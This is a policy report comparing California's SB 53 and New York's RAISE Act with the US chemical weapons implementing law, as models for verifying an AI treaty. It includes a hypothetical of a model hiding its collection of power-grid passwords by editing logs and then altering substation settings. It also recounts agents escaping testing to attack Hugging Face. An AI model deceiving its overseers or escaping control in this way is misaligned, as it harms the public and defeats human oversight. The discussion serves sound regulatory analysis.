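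Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold little would be exempt from these duties however big its models were. It would still have to report safety incidents, but it would face no fine under either law for failing to, because the fines also apply only to large developers.

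| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
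| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Register of developers | None | Public list of large developers |

### What developers publish and what they file

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it would hold back a model, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

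Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A small developer's report contains little more than the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

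Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including unreleased ones. California's SB 53 lets the developer choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state's own office must agree to the change.

Both states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

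The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and all large developers must name three contacts who can answer officials' questions. Developers must renew the statement at least every two years and can be fined $1,000 a day for not filing.

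### One incident, two sets of deadlines

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which both laws define in the same four ways. Three of them require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage

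The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer's staff in San Francisco and New York are using an unreleased model.

- **Monday 1 March, 9 a.m.** Engineers notice gaps in the model's activity logs. The cause could be an ordinary bug, so the company has nothing to report yet.
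- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.** They find that the model edited the logs to hide that it was collecting passwords for a power company's control system. They now have reason to believe that it deceived them, which starts New York's 72-hour period.
- **Thursday 4 March, noon.** They learn that the model has changed settings at a substation that supplies a hospital. Lives are in danger, so under both laws they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
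- **Friday 5 March.** New York's report is due at 9 a.m. and the emergency disclosure at noon.
- **Wednesday 17 March.** California's report is due, 15 days after the discovery.
- **1 January 2028.** Both states owe their legislatures an annual report that covers the incident in anonymised form.

The company could try to delay the California report. SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define "discovering", so the company might claim that it discovered nothing until its internal review ended on, say, 10 March, which would move the deadline to 25 March. New York's wording leaves less room for this, because the period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

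The emergency duty requires the developer to tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident, and neither law limits this to American authorities. If the emergency involved a substation in Ontario, the Canadian police might be the appropriate authority. This matters for a treaty because it is the only provision in either law that might require a company to report directly to a foreign government, though it covers only emergencies.

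### SB 53's first year

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies have complied with SB 53. California's incident reports and quarterly summaries are secret, and the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised report is not due until 1 January 2027. The public documents are easier to check, but they are weak evidence of what the law has changed because the big developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the act.

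The law's limits became clear in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. No deaths or injuries were reported, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, far short of $1 billion in damage. The deception category is the closest fit, since the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it also requires the incident to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

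In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

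In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to order models shut down, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These are only proposals, but Newsom has already signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors.

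California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly under older laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

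California seems to have learned more from its investigation than from its reporting law. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and then acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. These are allegations, and OpenAI may count incidents differently. A treaty partner relying on companies' own reports would still want to know that someone could ask follow-up questions.

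Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 with additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### How much of the sample agreement the reports would cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show that a legislature can require AI developers to report regularly and confidentially to a named office, with a fine for large companies that don't. Their quarterly summaries would come twice as often as the declarations in the sample agreement. But the summaries describe risks, while a treaty partner would want numbers and locations.

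The transparency reports come closest to a declaration of training runs. Developers must publish them only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so in principle each report is evidence that such a run took place. Any foreign government can already read them. But developers often publish similar documents for smaller models, and neither law requires them to disclose the number of operations or when and where a model was trained. A model that the company uses only internally doesn't need a transparency report.

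Neither law would support cluster declarations, because neither requires anyone to count chips or register a data centre. A cloud company that rents out chips without training frontier models has no duties under either law. Neither law gives state officials or foreign inspectors a right to enter a building.

New York could close part of this gap without a new statute. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate lets the state's office consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". Requiring developers to report how many operations each model took would probably fit that description. A chip inventory would be harder to justify, and the office could not extend rules under this law to cloud companies that the legislature left out.

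Employees might disclose information that companies withhold. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who went to a treaty inspector, and it may not protect one who went to outside safety evaluators. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

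### Getting the reports to Washington

The federal government could most simply get this material by asking the states for it. SB 53 lets California send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, although officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It does not mention sending the quarterly summaries, and it limits access to those summaries to people who need to know. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries with "other governmental entities". Neither state has to agree to a request. Newsom accuses the Trump administration of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI, so cooperation might depend on who is in power.

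A valid federal subpoena would require a state to hand over the reports even if its public records law exempts them from public disclosure. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act applies to any "person", which the Act defines to include state governments and their agencies. California would probably object that the federal government may not conscript state officials. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers, but it did not decide whether Congress could require states only to provide information.

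Subpoenaing the developer would usually be easier than demanding the information from the state, because the developer has the original assessments as well as the summaries. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. But in either case, the information must serve the Defense Production Act's own purposes, and section 705(d) would restrict passing it to a treaty partner.

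SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but breaks California law if it chooses that standard and doesn't meet it.

California can designate a federal guidance document, which could give a voluntary federal standard some legal force. For instance, if California designated the incident practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026, a developer that opted in would risk a state fine for ignoring them. California would first have to find the practices strict enough, and no designation is publicly known. New York has the same arrangement but also requires developers to send it a copy of each federal report.

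This provision could move incident reports to the federal government, but it would be of limited use for treaty verification. It covers only incident reporting, so the federal government could not use it to collect data on clusters or training runs. It also relies on companies choosing to report federally.

### Why a state could not supply the treaty partner itself

The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and its Compact Clause requires Congress's consent for any state "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. These limits would apply to California, where several leading developers have their headquarters and where a foreign government might seek a deal if the federal government did not collect the data.

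Under the clause, courts generally require consent only where an agreement would increase a state's power at the federal government's expense. In 2019 the Justice Department sued California for linking its carbon market to Quebec's, and a federal district judge ruled for the state in 2020. A state would find it much harder to defend regular reports to a foreign government on the most advanced US AI, because deciding what a rival may learn about strategic technology is close to the core of federal power.

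Even without a formal agreement, a state can go too far into foreign affairs. *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma when they bid for state contracts. Congress had given the president flexible power over sanctions on Burma. The Supreme Court struck down the state law without dissent, partly because it left the president with less to bargain with. If Congress authorised an AI agreement that depended on the two sides exchanging declarations of their clusters, a state that gave its data away would weaken the president's bargaining position in the same way.

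*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more relevant because it involved a disclosure law. California required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle these claims through a foundation and an international commission, which relied on insurers' voluntary cooperation. The Court struck down California's law by five votes to four because it conflicted with the president's approach. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that the executive agreements did not mention state disclosure laws.

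*Garamendi* suggests that a president might be able to displace a state's AI reporting duty with an executive agreement, even though the agreement could not by itself require companies to report to the federal government. The government would then have less information than before. The argument is uncertain because in *Medellín* the Court treated *Garamendi* as one of a narrow group of cases about settling claims against foreign governments. The argument would also apply only if the state duty interfered with the agreement, and SB 53's published frameworks probably would not.

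### The federal attempt to displace state AI laws

The Trump administration has been trying to get rid of state AI laws for reasons unrelated to treaties. It mainly argues that 50 different sets of state rules would slow innovation and burden start-ups in particular (UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). The legal tool is preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law.

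Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to use federal broadband money as leverage, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

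A federal disclosure standard could have been useful for a treaty because it would have given the federal government the reports directly. But the Federal Communications Commission regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and its authority over AI models is doubtful. No federal standard had replaced the state laws by early December 2026.

The order cannot override SB 53, because preemption requires a valid federal law and Congress has passed none on AI reporting. The Justice Department can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023 by rejecting a challenge to California's rules on pork from other states. Developers could also challenge the publication duties as compelled speech under the First Amendment. No court is known to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center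 has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so an agency could exempt a classified model from state reporting through a contract that bars the developer from discussing it.

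A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but Congress has not passed it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterms but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. The effect on verification would depend on the terms of any federal law. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing them, most developers would have no regular reporting duty. If it replaced them with a reporting duty of its own, the federal government would have its first statute requiring AI developers to report to it, which Congress could later extend to clusters and treaty partners.

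## How the chemical weapons law turns company reports into treaty data

Congress has required chemical companies to report regularly to the government because a treaty called for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires each member state to declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which administers the treaty. American companies supply the US data under the 1998 implementing statute, which also lets the government send it abroad.

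### A treaty that reaches ordinary factories

Earlier arms control treaties mostly limited weapons that governments owned, so they affected few private firms. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) that the chemical weapons treaty would bring "a fundamental change in the practice of arms control". A country can make poison gas with commercial equipment, and nearly all the ingredients have legitimate uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard agent in one step. Governments therefore wanted to know what private firms in other countries, such as ink and pesticide suppliers, were making.

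The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and the ingredients closest to them, which have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a risk but have some commercial uses, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large volumes, such as phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War. Companies must also declare factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because a government might convert those factories to make weapons.

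### What chemical companies feared

The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the treaty. Its 180 members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, and it had backed a ban since 1978. By then the industry no longer made chemical weapons. It wanted to help write the rules rather than have them imposed on it, and it expected that opposing the treaty would damage its image.

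The association's support was conditional, and its main worry was trade secrets. A study it commissioned found that a trained engineer could combine individually harmless filings with other information and work out a company's methods. Many companies were already obtaining competitors' filings by having consultants or law firms request them anonymously.

Companies also worried about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone, including foreigners, request federal records. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, but in 1993 courts generally applied the exemption to compulsory filings only if release would likely harm the company. (The Supreme Court rejected that condition in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019.) The federal appeals court in Washington had also held that a company's "confidential" label did not always qualify information for the exemption.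 Small firms had the most to lose, since some depended on expertise in a single chemical reaction. They also had fewer staff to fill in forms.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought these risks were manageable. Spies had cheaper methods, such as bribing an employee, so the treaty would probably add little to the espionage companies already faced. But the office concluded that the implementing statute would have to protect business information.

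Congress could not rely on the reports companies already filed with environmental and safety regulators instead of writing a new statute. The laws governing those reports did not allow the government to release the data to an international organisation, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected that amending them all would be slow. The reporting thresholds and deadlines also differed from the convention's. A factory had to report to the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal pollution register, if it made or processed 25,000 pounds (about 11.3 tonnes) of a listed chemical, and it had until 1 July to report on the previous year. The convention set a threshold of one tonne for thiodiglycol and gave governments until the end of March.

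A government that tried to reuse existing AI reports for a treaty would meet similar difficulties.

### Thirty-two months without company data

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected Congress to deal with the treaty and the statute together, by July 1994. It took much longer, and the two came 18 months apart:

- **25 April 1997:** The United States ratifies the convention, which enters into force four days later.
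- **29 May 1997:** Initial declarations are due, 30 days after entry into force.
- **21 October 1998:** The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* becomes law.
- **25 June 1999:** President Clinton signs Executive Order 13128, which delegates the rule-writing to the Commerce Department.
- **21 July 1999:** Commerce publishes a proposed rule and allows 30 days for comments.
- **30 December 1999:** Commerce publishes an interim rule, which binds companies while the department continues to revise it.

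Congress took the first 18 months to pass the implementing statute. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, but a statute needs a majority in both chambers, and the House had no bill in spring 1997. In a client advisory, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro predicted that the reporting deadlines would probably slip until the statute and regulations were in place. The executive branch then took another 14 months to issue the regulations. The Act required the president to choose the rule-writing agencies by executive order, and issuing that order took eight of those months.

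The United States could still declare its own weapons stocks and laboratories during this period. It had no power to make companies report, so it could not produce a complete account of its industry. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), the proposed rule from the Commerce office now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out what the government still had to collect:

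- technical descriptions of civilian Schedule 1 facilities
- Schedule 2 production, processing and consumption for each year from 1994 to 1996
- Schedule 3 production for 1996
- production ranges for other organic chemicals in 1996
- annual declarations for 1997 and 1998
- any production of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons since 1 January 1946

Commerce filled a small part of the gap early, in May 1999, by using its export-control powers to require annual reports and advance notice of Schedule 1 exports. Those powers did not cover what a factory made and sold domestically, which was most of what the OPCW wanted to know about.

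The delay also made the first filing harder. The proposed rule gave companies 90 days from publication to send everything at once, including figures that were by then up to six years old. Chemical companies probably had old sales ledgers to work from, but if an AI developer were asked in 2032 how many operations it used in 2026, it might already have deleted the logs.

If the sample agreement had followed the same timetable, with its first declaration due six months after it took effect, the United States would have missed five declarations in a row. A treaty partner could reasonably ask for the statute and regulations before the agreement takes effect.

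### The reporting duty

The 1998 Act also makes it a crime to possess or use chemical weapons, and the Supreme Court narrowed that part in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The reporting duty is separate and comes from section 401, which requires the government to issue regulations covering "each person located in the United States" who produces, processes, consumes, exports or imports a chemical subject to the convention, or proposes to do so. "Person" includes companies, universities, state governments and foreign government bodies. The regulations exempt Defense and Energy Department facilities, which report separately.

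The chemical weapons law bases reporting on a plant's location, which is the right test for a treaty that covers activity on a country's territory. A foreign company with a chemical plant in Virginia has to report, whereas Commerce's 2024 draft rule on AI would not have covered a foreign company renting chips there.

Section 401 also defines how much the government may ask. Companies must file the reports that the government reasonably needs to give the OPCW "the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. The government can therefore demand information because it is needed for the treaty. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not authorize demands on that basis. The standard in Section 401 also protects companies, because the government cannot use the chemical weapons law to demand information that the OPCW does not need.

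Congress left the president little choice about whether to collect the data. The Act requires the government to write the regulations "expeditiously" and has no sunset clause. President Trump ended the AI reporting duty in January 2025 by revoking an executive order, but a president who wanted to end chemical reporting would have to persuade Congress to repeal the Act or openly disregard it.

### One plant's declaration

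Suppose a company's Ohio plant produces 800 kg of pure thiodiglycol in 2026, plus a mixture containing another 300 kg at a concentration of 32%. The declaration threshold is one tonne. *Part 713*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's current regulations on Schedule 2 chemicals, counts the thiodiglycol in a mixture only if its concentration is at least 30%. The total is therefore 1,100 kg, and the company must declare it. At a concentration of 25%, the 300 kg would not count, and the company would not have to file a declaration.

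The company's dealings with the government would go as follows:

1. **By 3 September 2025**, if it expects to pass one tonne in 2026, it files a declaration of anticipated activities.
2. **During 2026**, if it decides to raise production by 20% or more above that forecast, it must say so at least 15 days before the extra production begins.
3. **By 28 February 2027**, it files its declaration for 2026, with quantities rounded to the nearest 10 kg.
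4. **Commerce checks the forms.** If the company did not need to file, Commerce returns the declaration, keeps no copy and explains the decision in a letter. Otherwise it adds the figures to the national totals.
5. **Commerce passes the data to the State Department**, which is the United States National Authority, the office that deals with the treaty body on the country's behalf.
6. **By 31 March 2027**, 90 days after the end of the year, the State Department sends the American declaration to The Hague.

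Commerce and the State Department have only 31 days between the company's reporting deadline and their own. The sample agreement's joint commission would need a similar gap.

If the Ohio company makes no thiodiglycol in 2027 or 2028, it still has to file for both years, because the filing duty depends on production over three calendar years. It would declare zero production. Officials could learn from the zero that production triggered the duty and then stopped, which a blank would not show. The 2024 AI draft required a similar series of statements from developers that had stopped training large models.

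The threshold applies separately to each plant, meaning a relatively self-contained building or area, and to each activity. A plant that produces 800 kg and consumes 300 kg has nothing to declare. Nor does a company with two separate plants on the same site that each produce 800 kg, even though they make 1.6 tonnes in total. An AI treaty that counted each data hall or training stage separately would similarly encourage developers to split up their work to stay under the threshold.

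A company that only trades in thiodiglycol files a different document, called a report. If it exports two tonnes in a year, it tells Commerce the amounts and destinations, and the government adds them to the national totals without naming the exporter to the OPCW. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* (2006) explains that the OPCW receives site-by-site data only for declared facilities. An AI agreement could divide companies the same way, naming the owners of large clusters but giving only totals for chip distributors.

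At 1.1 tonnes, the Ohio plant would be on the OPCW's list but would not face routine inspections, which start at ten times the declaration threshold.

### What the law keeps confidential

The 1998 Act protects "confidential business information", which it defines more precisely than section 705 does. The definition covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Its examples include chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods, the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes, sales and shipments, prices, research data and personnel data.

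The Commerce Department has applied this definition to its forms question by question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 718* lists the fields that officials treat as confidential without any request from the company. The Ohio company's forms would fare like this:

| Form | Subject | Confidential automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Identity of the facility or trading company | No |
| 2-2 | The plant | One question only |
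| 2-3 | The chemical | Yes |
| 2-3A | Sales and transfers inside the United States | Yes |
| 2-3B | Exports and imports | Yes |
| 2-3C | Planned activities | Yes |

A company that wants to protect information that isn't covered automatically must identify it in a cover letter and describe how disclosure would harm its competitive position. This suits chemical companies, whose factories are usually easy to find, but it would suit AI companies less well because the address of a large computing cluster may be as sensitive as its size. An AI statute would probably have to protect locations automatically.

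Under section 404(a) of the Act, the government may not release confidential business information in response to a freedom-of-information request. This addressed the industry's 1993 complaint, because a company whose data met the definition would not have to prove in each case that release would harm it. Two trade associations asked for a similar exemption in their comments on the 2024 AI rule.

### Permission to send it abroad

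Under the next subsection of the Act, information "shall be disclosed or otherwise provided" to the OPCW's staff or other member states, in accordance with the convention. No current law on AI reporting has such a provision. Because of the word "shall", officials do not have to decide each time whether sharing would serve the national interest, and the president does not have to make the kind of finding that section 705(d) requires.

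The government does not warn companies when it sends their data to The Hague, and they cannot object. They know from the start that the forms exist to supply that data.

Congress added three other exceptions to the secrecy rule:

- **Congressional committees** with jurisdiction can obtain the data if the chair or the senior minority member asks in writing. They may not pass it on unless the law allows it.
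- **Law enforcement** can use it. Officials must give it to other federal agencies to enforce the Act "or any other law", and must produce it in legal proceedings where it is relevant, protecting its confidentiality as far as practicable.
- **The national interest** can justify publication. The State Department decides this case by case with other agencies.

The enforcement exception is broad, and AI companies would probably fight it. If an AI law used the same wording, a developer's declaration of a training run could go to the Federal Trade Commission or to prosecutors in an unrelated case. The company would then have a reason to write its declarations as narrowly as it could. But if the law barred enforcement agencies from seeing declarations, a company might use a treaty filing to shield facts that an investigator would otherwise have found.

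Before publishing a company's information in the national interest, the government must notify the company and wait at least 30 days, unless national security or law enforcement requires otherwise. If the company objects, it is entitled to a hearing, and the State Department must answer the objection at least ten days before the planned release.

### Storage in The Hague

The OPCW lets governments mark what they submit as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". US policy is to mark all facility information in declarations "protected", so the Ohio plant's name and address would have that status at the OPCW even though its Form 2-1 is not automatically confidential in the United States. Officials choose between "protected" and "highly protected" for business information that inspectors see during a visit.

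Confidentiality labels govern who can see the data and how staff must store it. Staff see confidential data only if they need it for their work, and as far as possible they handle it in a form that does not identify the facility. Inspectors must keep the secrets they learn during their employment and for five years afterwards.

The OPCW can also pass some declaration data to other member states that ask for it. Those states must protect the data at the confidentiality level the United States chose, but a company still has to trust each government that receives it.

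By 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had never received a complaint from a member state or plant operator that it had leaked trade secrets, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. That precedent was encouraging, but the agency's remit was narrower and competition in the chemical market was fiercer. The comparison is even weaker for the sample agreement, because the main risk would be the treaty partner itself. Careful storage at a joint commission would keep American cluster data from third countries, but the rival government would already have the data.

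### Penalties for leaks

A current or former federal employee who knowingly and wilfully gives protected data to an unauthorised person can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under section 705. The government can also seize the offender's property. Section 404 extends these rules to OPCW staff, but the convention gives them legal immunity for their official acts unless the organisation's director-general waives it for an individual. When the Senate approved the treaty, it provided for withholding American funding if the organisation refused to waive immunity for someone who misused business secrets, according to Pillsbury Madison & Sutro.

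Congress also provided penalties that do not depend on a prosecution. They apply mainly where a leak has cost the United States money because a court held it liable to the company:

- The responsible official faces a ban on entering the United States, and sanctions for at least ten years.
- Foreign companies that knowingly helped face the same sanctions, including frozen assets and the loss of bank credit.
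- A foreign government that knowingly helped loses arms sales and most aid for at least five years, though the president can waive this for national security reasons.

These threats would work best against a country that wanted American weapons or loans. They would do little to deter China, which buys no American arms and already faces US restrictions on its access to advanced chips.

Companies can sue the United States for compensation if a leak by American or OPCW officials amounts to the government taking their property. They must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy. Such leaks are normally hard to prove, since a company's first clue might be a foreign competitor selling the same product for less. The Act therefore requires only a prima facie case from the company, meaning enough evidence to support the claim if unanswered, and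 the government must then disprove it. This moves some of the treaty's risk from companies to taxpayers. A developer with billions of dollars invested in a model would probably want the same terms, but the government might hesitate to offer them because a single claim could be enormous.

### Finding the companies

Before the system started, officials had only rough forecasts of how many American sites it would cover, and these fell as the start approached. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates of 200 to 300 plants above the Schedule 2 threshold, about 1,000 above the Schedule 3 threshold, and at least 10,000 making other organic chemicals in declarable amounts. By 1997 Pillsbury Madison & Sutro estimated about 100 for Schedule 2, 1,000 for Schedule 3 and 3,000 for the rest. These estimates predate the first company filings, so they show the scale Congress was planning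 for. The Act requires the president to send Congress an annual report naming every company that files.

Many of those companies did not know the treaty affected them. In early 1993 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars in five cities, and 110 took part. Some small firms did not read the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

The US government would have much less trouble finding the largest AI companies, because there are few of them. The chemical precedent would become more relevant if a treaty set a low threshold for clusters, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. The treaty would then cover universities and small firms that have never dealt with an arms control agency.

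### What happens to a company that does not report

A company that wilfully fails to file a declaration or keep the required records violates section 405 of the Act. The civil fine was $5,000 per violation when Congress passed the Act, half the maximum criminal fine under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Inflation adjustments have since raised it, but it is still small for a large company. Knowing violations are also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. The State and Commerce departments both have a role in enforcement, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

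Before imposing a fine, the government must notify the company and offer it a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge weighs factors such as the company's ability to pay, its past violations and whether it has a compliance programme. The company can appeal to a federal appeals court within 30 days of the final order.

The fine seems designed for companies that forget a form or find it a nuisance. It would not deter an AI developer that wanted to conceal a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Section 502 provides a stronger remedy by letting the government ask a federal court to order any action that the Act or the convention requires. A company that defied the order would be in contempt, and the judge could increase the fines until it filed the report.

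## Inspections and warrants under the chemical weapons law

The OPCW checks companies' declarations by sending inspectors to some of the plants. Unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the 1998 Act provides a legal way for these foreign inspectors to enter private property in the United States. The owner can still refuse them entry, and the government then has to persuade a judge to issue a warrant.

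Most visits are routine inspections of plants that have declared large quantities of chemicals. The treaty also lets another member state demand a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation. A challenge inspection can take place anywhere in the country, even at a site that has never had to file a declaration. If the owner refuses, the Act requires the government to meet a much harder test than it would for a routine inspection.

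### A routine inspection, step by step

Suppose the Ohio plant raises its thiodiglycol output from 1.1 tonnes a year to 12. It is now above the inspection threshold of 10 tonnes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a visit could go like this:

- **Monday, 8 a.m.** The OPCW notifies the State Department. It must do so at least 48 hours before its inspectors reach the plant.
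- **Monday, 2 p.m.** The State Department's written notice reaches the company, just inside a six-hour target. Commerce sends its own notice, asking whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing.
- **Monday, 6 p.m.** The company's four hours to consent run out. If it has not agreed, Commerce has 38 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors arrive.
- **Tuesday.** If the company asked for help, Commerce staff come to prepare the site, free of charge.
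- **Wednesday, 8 a.m.** The inspectors arrive with an American host team. The company briefs them for up to three hours, which do not count towards the time limit.
- **Sunday, 11 a.m.** The 96 hours end, unless the host team has agreed to an extension. The inspectors have another 24 hours to go through their preliminary findings with the host team and the company.

Plants that make Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals get 120 hours' notice, and their inspections last at most 24 hours.

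Commerce leads the US government host team, which escorts the inspectors throughout. The team's leader decides whether a request to see a particular building or record is reasonable. The inspectors may look at storage areas, pipes, reaction vessels and laboratories, take photographs and interview staff. They can also see the records behind the company's declaration, going back to the start of the previous calendar year. On a first visit they assess how dangerous the plant's chemicals are and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return, up to a limit of two inspections a year per site.

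### Hiding what the inspectors do not need

Managed access lets inspectors see enough to check a declaration while shielding unrelated secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* suggests covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers, blacking out irrelevant parts of records, limiting how many inspectors enter an area and routing them around certain rooms. The company must identify its own confidential information, because the host team will not otherwise treat it as confidential.

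The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. Commerce Department rules also bar them from seeing technology on the government's list of controlled military items without official permission.

The State Department can require the company to provide a chemical sample. The company decides whether its own staff or the inspectors take it, and the sample may not leave the United States for analysis. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, laboratories may test it only for scheduled chemicals that the company did not declare.

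The OPCW sends its final report to the State Department about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague. The report gives no pass or fail grade. Commerce forwards a copy to the company, which has at least seven working days to comment. Commerce then lists anything the company must correct, such as an inaccurate declaration. Within 90 days, the company must also report its costs from the inspection.

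The US government and the OPCW can also sign a facility agreement, which sets the procedures for future visits to one site. An agreement is the default for Schedule 2 plants unless the owner and the OPCW agree that it is unnecessary. By 2025, only two American facilities had requested and received one, according to Commerce's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*. An agreement does not oblige the company to consent to later visits.

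### The two warrants

An owner can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs a warrant, and the type depends on the inspection.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Administrative | Criminal |
| Sites | Declared plants above the inspection threshold | Any location |
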